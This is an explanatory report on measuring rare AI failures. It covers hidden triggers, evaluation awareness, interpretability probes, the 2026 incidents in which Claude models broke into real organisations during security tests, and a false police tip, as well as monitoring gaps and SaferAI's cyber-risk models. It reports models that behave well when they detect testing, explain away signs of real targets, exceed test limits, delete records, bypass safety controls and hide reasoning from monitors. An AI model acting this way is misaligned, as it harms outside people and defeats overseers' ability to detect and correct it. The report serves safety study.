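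Some failures occur only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and treats everyone else normally. If nobody in the test set says this, the measured failure rate will be zero however many tests there are. If one in a million users says it, even a random set of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a user.

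For an accidental trigger that rare, the bound would still hold, because a billion uses would produce only about 1,000 failures. The bound no longer holds when somebody chooses the inputs. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, so the average failure rate over ordinary users doesn't measure the attacker's chance of success. A trigger can also become common after testing ends. For example, a model that behaved badly only when the date was later than its release would pass every test beforehand but could fail every time it was used afterwards.

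### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The 3/*n* bound treats all clean tests alike, but some come closer to failing than others. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt might get dangerous instructions on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the share of attempts that produce the bad behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so evaluators can forecast it for a large set of prompts from a small one.

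The pattern is easiest to see if we write the probability as 10^(−*z*), where a lower *z* means a more dangerous prompt. In the method, *z* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements, and the others are forecasts that assume *z* keeps falling to three-quarters of its previous value.

| Number of prompts | *z* | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
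|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each prompt's score, −ln(−ln *p*), against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

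They tested the method on prompts asking for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, they did so 86% of the time. The method gave too low a probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

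On a logarithmic scale, forecasts in the main test were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny, but even a small probability matters when a model receives billions of requests. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 39%.

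These experiments mainly measured the probability of a specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Like the 3/*n* bound, the forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test sets, so using the method for a billion requests assumes the line stays straight far beyond the range they checked. The method would also fail on a model with a trigger, because test prompts that lack the trigger give no near misses to extrapolate from,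 and the forecast would describe only the untriggered model.

### Models that recognise a test

A hidden objective is hardest to detect when its trigger is the absence of a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, better sampling won't reveal its failures.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its automated audits, in which one AI system puts another through invented scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document Anthropic published about the model's testing, reports evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

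To get these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The 43% includes only transcripts that score 6 or more, which means that the readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. This standard is stricter than counting remarks such as "this looks like a test", and it includes cases in which the model never mentions its suspicion.

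The percentage does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The critic mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. Suppose, for illustration, that testers see misconduct in 1% of the transcripts where awareness made no difference, and in none of the other 43%. The overall rate is 0.57%. If the model would have misbehaved in 1% of those other scenarios without awareness, the true rate is 1%, less than twice what the testers saw. But if those were the most tempting scenarios and it would have misbehaved in 20% of them, the true rate is about 9%, or 16 times what the testers saw.

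Anthropic has given reasons not to read too much into such figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more refusals and a change in their wording, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. It found clear cases of evaluation awareness mainly in the most extreme scenarios. If that is right, results from ordinary scenarios are more trustworthy, but the extreme scenarios are designed to reveal the worst behaviour.

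The company also trains its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. If this training works, evaluation awareness will be harmless. But ordinary tests can't confirm that it has worked, because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them too.

Observing real use avoids part of the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs monitored inside the company, the model had worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete users' tasks, not pursue a goal of its own, and found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception.

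This evidence comes from real work, but it includes only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic found some misconduct only when it later searched its records. According to the same document, the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Even a rate just below 0.01% would mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

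Developers can also make tests more realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure of realism based on how easily someone can distinguish an audit transcript from a real interaction. It also studied the effect of giving the auditor access to real resources from deployment.

A more direct check is to alter the model's internal activity so that it is less likely to treat a situation as a test, and then repeat the test. If misconduct increases, the original result was too favourable. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering of this kind worked better than more complex methods. Such an experiment could supply the missing estimate for Mythos 5.2, but the result would need careful interpretation. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and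 steering against evaluation awareness might also create misconduct that would never occur in real use.

### Evidence from the training data

A developer might screen training data to prevent hidden objectives that tests could miss. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass such a screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

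Screening training data can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Like many models, it had been trained partly on answers written by another model. For some small groups of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know exactly which examples carry a trait past a filter. Finding nothing wrong in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has no unwanted traits, even for a developer that can read all of the data.

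### What reading a model's internals adds

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers mostly examine activations, the numbers a model calculates while processing a particular text, and try to work out what they represent. If they could do this reliably, they could look for a hidden objective directly instead of waiting for a prompt to expose it.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but Lindsey reports progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already bases some monitoring on these tools,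 but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Many models work through a problem in text before answering, and monitors read this text for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading activations could recover some of the lost information, and Anthropic's figure of 43% for evaluation awareness already depends on this method.

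Activations can also help detect when a trigger is affecting a model. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in activations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could detect when a model with a planted trigger was about to behave dangerously, even though the model had seemed safe in training. Testers don't have to guess the trigger in advance if a probe is running when the trigger occurs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by automated reviewers and then people.

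The gains have been smaller for audits. Tools for reading or altering activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the AuditBench models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Tools that only changed the inputs did better overall, and outside auditors can use some of them without access to a model's internals.

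The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful may get worse as AI develops. This makes it hard to quantify how much reassurance a clean result provides. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". A developer that finds a hidden objective in a model's activations can confirm it by experiment and delay the release, but if it finds nothing, it needs to know how often its tools would detect an objective that was there. Nobody has measured that rate for commercial models.

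## Incidents found late in Anthropic's records in 2026

Developers cannot test for every failure before release, so they also have to monitor their models and notice failures in time to act. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during security tests. At least one of the break-ins had happened about three months earlier. The company had kept full transcripts of what the models wrote and did, but had not noticed the break-ins recorded in them.

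### Three break-ins during security tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic uses them to measure how well a model can attack computers, so it runs them without the safeguards that block attacks in its released products. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

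Anthropic searched its records only after a competitor had reported a similar problem. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not detected the intrusions themselves.

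Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour, and then entered a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

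### A fourth break-in and a wider search

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These transcripts came from tests that also had internet access, and one of them recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. It dated from January 2026, making it the oldest of the four, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

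Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would have about a 5% chance of catching all four, so Anthropic's search could be missing about half. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it ran the search. It could estimate the detection rate better by planting invented incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds, much as AuditBench did with hidden behaviours.

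### From a configuration mistake to a fault in the models

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves differently from how its developers intend. The models had mostly written in their reasoning that the outside systems were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

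By September, Anthropic still blamed the open internet connection but now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

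Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, edit its input and check whether it acts differently. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier transcript, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

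Resampling also showed that the research model continued the attack in most repeated runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Estimates of future risk depend on why the incidents happened. If an open connection was the whole cause, closing it would remove most of the danger. If the models tend to explain away signs that they are causing harm, similar incidents could happen wherever they have internet access. A case in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) supports the second possibility. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during its own security tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed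 this on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

Mythos 5 may be unusually bad in this respect. Anthropic simulated the incident involving Mythos 5 and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse. Anthropic's pre-release audit gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The audit did not include a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

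Waiting for the full analysis in July would have delayed a useful warning to other developers, whom Anthropic urged to search their own records. A quick report can still describe what happened, since the transcripts mostly show that, and leave the causes open until experiments can identify them.

### New rules for security tests

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. By default, test machines should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. Instructions should forbid the model to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no connection, so that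 they still apply if the connection turns out to be open.

Anthropic also built a monitor that runs during its own tests. If a model aggressively probes the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company uses a modified version in training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor.

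Anthropic later checked its live monitors and found that they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is good evidence that the same failure would not go unnoticed again, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because Anthropic built the monitors after learning of the incidents.

### The October report and a false tip to police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious misconduct. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a restriction or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. According to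 Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

One case involved a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that it filled in the police form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

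The tip was marked as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it does not seem to have diverted police resources and that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from*), 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable.

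The tip did little harm partly through luck, because a more convincing one might have led detectives to question an innocent person. Sending it would also have been easy to prevent. A model that acts on randomly selected web pages will sooner or later meet a form with real consequences, but developers can let it practise on copies of pages whose forms send nothing. The tip was harder to find afterwards, because filling in forms is a normal job for an AI agent and a search for break-ins could easily miss it.

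### Three incident rates from the same summer

The six runs that Anthropic found in July were among 141,006 it searched, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Other records from the same year give very different figures.

| Records | Total | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security tests of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's July search | 141,006 | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
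| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is about 14 million times the lowest, mostly because the totals include different kinds of records. The wider search included a huge number of records in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The July search covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but some may not have had it. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 6 in 1,000. AISI also counted any action outside the test's limits that affected real people or organisations, which may be a broader category than break-ins.

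None of these is a rate for ordinary use. The models in the tests had instructions to attack something, worked without the usual safeguards and, in Anthropic's four incidents, ran for 10 to 34 hours. Few customers ask for anything similar. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Break-ins are therefore probably much rarer in ordinary use. Other failures, such as sending a false form, may be more common because a customer's agent has more opportunities to do this than a model in a capture-the-flag exercise.

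The July figure is not an upper bound either. If the search had missed nothing and the runs were independent, standard statistics would put the 95% upper limit at about 1 in 12,000. But four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and hit the same company, so they count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. The search also missed a whole set of relevant transcripts, and it could have missed incidents in the records it did cover. Adding only the January run to the July total would not correct the rate, because the newly found transcripts would also have to be counted.

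### Where the delay arose

Monitoring reduces harm only if several steps happen in order. The developer logs what a model does and selects a sample of the logs to check. Software flags suspicious records, and a person reads them to judge whether the problem is real. Staff then escalate a real problem to someone who can stop the system, and the company reports it to the people affected and to the public. Time to detection is the interval between a failure and when someone recognises it.

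| Incident | Happened | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Earliest of the break-ins reported in July | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| False tip to police | 18 July | More than two months later | 9 October |

Most of the delay came before anyone recognised a problem. The April incident went unnoticed for at least 85 days, but Anthropic published an account of it six days after finding it. In the police tip case, at most about 19 days passed between discovery and the call to the police.

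Anthropic still had the transcripts of the break-ins, so a lack of logs did not keep it from finding them. But logging has failed elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single setting switched off both the filters and the logging on platforms where about 50,000 contractors used Claude. A fault like this can last a long time because it also stops the records that might reveal it.

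Sampling was a bigger problem. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of agents its staff used, but it acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most tests it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July, and a sample of 10% about a 47% chance. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

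Checking every transcript would not have been enough. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true. A monitor that gives more weight to a model's actions than to its explanations should be harder to mislead in this way.

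Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags on faulty training exercises as false positives, which kept those exercises in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. When a failure is rare, most flags are false alarms, and reviewers can easily come to expect the next one to be false too.

Slow detection also leaves time for further harm. The same partner had built all four tests, and each had a connection that was open by mistake. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in within a week, it might have checked the partner's other tests and prevented the next three. An average time to detection would understate the problem, because it can include only incidents somebody has found.

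### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report published in March, divides monitoring into six categories. It draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

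| Category | Question | Something to check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Its error rate after a supplier updates the model |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and gaps in the logs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether staff can tell when an answer needs checking |
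| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract confidential files |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether the records required by law exist |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Changes in users' well-being over many months |

The list is a useful reminder that a company can watch one thing closely and neglect another. OpenAI measured how much users liked GPT-4o, which is roughly a question about human factors, but didn't measure how months of flattery affected them. The list fits the Anthropic incidents less well because none of its six questions, as worded, is specifically about a system that harms outsiders while doing its assigned task, although the question about functionality comes close.

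Rao and colleagues also cover only systems that are already at least partly in use. The break-ins in Anthropic's records happened during pre-release tests, so a company that began monitoring only at launch would have missed them. For a model that can act on the internet, monitoring has to start as soon as anyone runs it.

Several gaps described in the NIST report match what went wrong at Anthropic. Rao and colleagues found that developers and users share too little information about incidents, that logging is difficult when a system is spread across many machines, and that deceptive behaviour is hard to identify. They also list open questions about who should monitor, how often, and how much to automate. Irregular built the tests and Anthropic supplied the models, and neither noticed the open connection. An agreement making one of them responsible for checking it might have prevented the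 break-ins.

These findings come from workshops and published papers, so they describe what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring fails. The report does not include a typical time to detection or a rate of missed incidents, which a developer would need to compare itself with others.

### The price of looking, in money and privacy

Cost is one reason companies check only samples. Suppose an AI review costs five cents per transcript. Reviewing all 481 million transcripts would cost about $24 million, while reviewing only the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan picked out would cost $460,000. The cheaper method misses any incident in which the first scan detects no sign of internet access, because Claude never reviews it. Fully reviewing a small random sample of the rejected transcripts would show roughly how often that happens, unless such failures are extremely rare.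 Rao and colleagues also report difficulty scaling up monitoring systems quickly and hiring people with the right skills.

Searching records of ordinary use raises more privacy problems than searching records of tests. A transcript of a capture-the-flag exercise usually contains no private information, so Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of internal records without reading customers' conversations. But customers ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that searched all of those conversations as thoroughly would expose far more private information to its own staff and to anyone who broke into its systems.

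Deleting records early protects users' privacy but can destroy evidence of incidents. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have had no record of the January break-in, the April one or the tip to the police by the time it went looking. Developers could reduce this conflict by keeping records of an agent's actions on outside systems, such as sending a form or running a command, for a year, and deleting the private conversation around them after a month unless a monitor had flagged it. Investigators would sometimes lose the reasons behind an action, but they could still find out what the model did and warn the people it affected.

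## Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks and other risks

Anthropic could search its records for break-ins that had already happened, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge attacks that nobody has yet made with it. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with reactor accidents. They split an accident into steps, estimate each step and combine the estimates. The research organisation SaferAI has adapted this approach to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

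Developers usually test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold. Both papers start by objecting that these tests don't measure risk, so nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces the harm or whether the reduction is enough.

### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

The analysts first build scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The lists in the method paper give 560 combinations, from which the analysts keep a handful that are common, realistic and likely to get worse with AI.

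They then break each scenario into four parameters:

*yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, analysts split the attack into stages, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. The attack fails if any stage fails, so they multiply the chances of success at each stage. Small stages are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. With too many stages, however, experts start to imagine different routes through the attack, and any list of routes will leave out some that a real criminal would find.

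The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. The fourth is to choose key risk indicators, measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the parameters. SaferAI uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they cost far more and each covers only the model it tested.

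In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift, which here means how much each parameter changes when attackers have an AI that reaches a given benchmark score. Finally, a computer combines all the estimates and their ranges into a range for yearly harm.

### A small example with single values and then with ranges

Suppose 20 gangs each send false invoices to 50 companies a year. 2% of these attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £40,000. These invented figures give 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and a loss of £800,000 a year.

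If AI lets each gang try 100 companies and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss triples to £2.4 million. The cyber study divides such an increase among the parameters on a logarithmic scale, because they are multiplied together. Doubling the attempts accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 37%.

Now suppose the analysts are unsure of all four original numbers, and are 90% confident that each true value lies between a third of their best guess and three times it. Multiplying the four lowest values gives a loss of about £10,000, and multiplying the four highest gives about £65 million. This range is too wide, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction.

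Monte Carlo simulation gives a more sensible range. A computer draws a random value for each parameter, favouring values near the best guess, and multiplies the four together. It repeats this many thousands of times. The first few draws might look like this.

| Draw | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Success rate | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 90 | 1.0% | £60,000 | £648,000 |
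| 2 | 35 | 40 | 4.0% | £25,000 | £1,400,000 |
| 3 | 18 | 25 | 1.5% | £30,000 | £202,500 |
| 4 | 30 | 110 | 3.0% | £70,000 | £6,930,000 |

If the four parameters are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), 90% of the simulated results fall between about £89,000 and £7.2 million. Half are below £800,000 (the median), but the mean is £1.95 million because a few very large losses raise it. The mode, the value around which results cluster most densely, is only about £130,000. A published estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a mean, median or mode.

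### Ransomware attacks on small companies

The cyber study sets out in full one of its models of an attack without AI. In this model, a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, steals data, and uses ransomware, a type of malicious software, to encrypt the company's files. It then demands payment to unlock them.

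| Parameter | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The ransom figure is low because of the assumption that 70% of victims pay nothing. Multiplying the chances of success at nine uncertain stages gives an overall chance of 6.4%. The most likely values for the stages range from 50% (running malicious code) to 90% (collecting data). The yearly loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million worldwide.

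Murray and colleagues arrive at ten gangs by starting with about 700 criminal groups that use ransomware supplied by larger organisations. They assume that 200 of these are the right size, 80 of the 200 attack companies this small, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of the 32 get in through a software flaw. They also check the result against outside figures. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the model implies, yearly ransoms would total about $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million.

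The number of attempts is less certain. The study uses 200 a year, a compromise between 150 based on the gang's working capacity, 350 based on past attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the gang motivated. The figure of 350 is based on evidence of three or four successful attacks a year per "affiliate". The study treats an affiliate as one person and multiplies by ten, but elsewhere it uses the word for the whole gang. If an affiliate is the whole gang, 3.5 successes a year at a 6.4% success rate would take about 55 attempts. Using 55 instead of 200 would reduce the estimated yearly loss from $102 million to $28 million. Two criminals who pleaded guilty had each made at least four to six attacks a year, which fits treating an affiliate as one person, but the busiest criminals may be the most likely to get caught.

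### From a benchmark score to a probability

The cyber study uses two benchmarks. Cybench has about 40 capture-the-flag exercises, like those in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers chose the more relevant benchmark for each parameter and ranked its tasks by difficulty.

They then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and to estimate the parameter for criminals who had that AI. In the method paper, "reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. Asking this about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives five points on a curve, from which an analyst can read a value for any AI with a known score. The next table gives some of the most likely values for the ransomware model. The figures for criminals with AI come from simulated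 experts, which are language models instructed to answer as specialists.

| Parameter | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
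| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

The small fall in the second row makes no sense, because an AI that can do the hardest tasks can also do the easier ones. The simulated experts made this kind of mistake for several parameters. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty.

Placing a real AI on the curve requires another approximation, because AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best available BountyBench result came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which solved five tasks. The study ranked these 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47, which adds up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the study treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had failed 12 of them.

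For the human experts' estimates, the study used a nearby task ranked 13th in the paper's text but 16th in its table. If the table is right, the study's rule called for a task ranked 3rd instead. The experts' estimates for the AI of October 2025 would then describe a more capable system than the rule allows.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probability or severity estimates from people with relevant knowledge. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They first made their estimates separately, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then estimated again. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range.

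The ransomware model alone required 50 such answers from each person, which took weeks or months of part-time work. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected yearly harm. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, who use deceptive emails to redirect payments. An AI that mastered both benchmarks raised the harm further. All four parameters contributed to the increases. In the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals.

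Estimated harm fell in the other two models, which cover ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the fall also had a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the original no-AI estimates, and narrowing a lopsided range lowers its mean. In the invoice example, shrinking each range from a factor of three either way to a factor of two would cut the mean loss from £1.95 million to £1.14 million, even with every best guess unchanged. The fall in estimated harm is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

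The ranges for total harm are very wide. With the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small companies runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. With an AI that masters both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the mode rises from $103 million to $196 million.

The $103 million can't be compared directly with the $102 million calculated without AI, because the first figure is a mode and the second is a product of best guesses. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. In the invoice example, the mode was £130,000 and the product of best guesses was £800,000 for the same risk.

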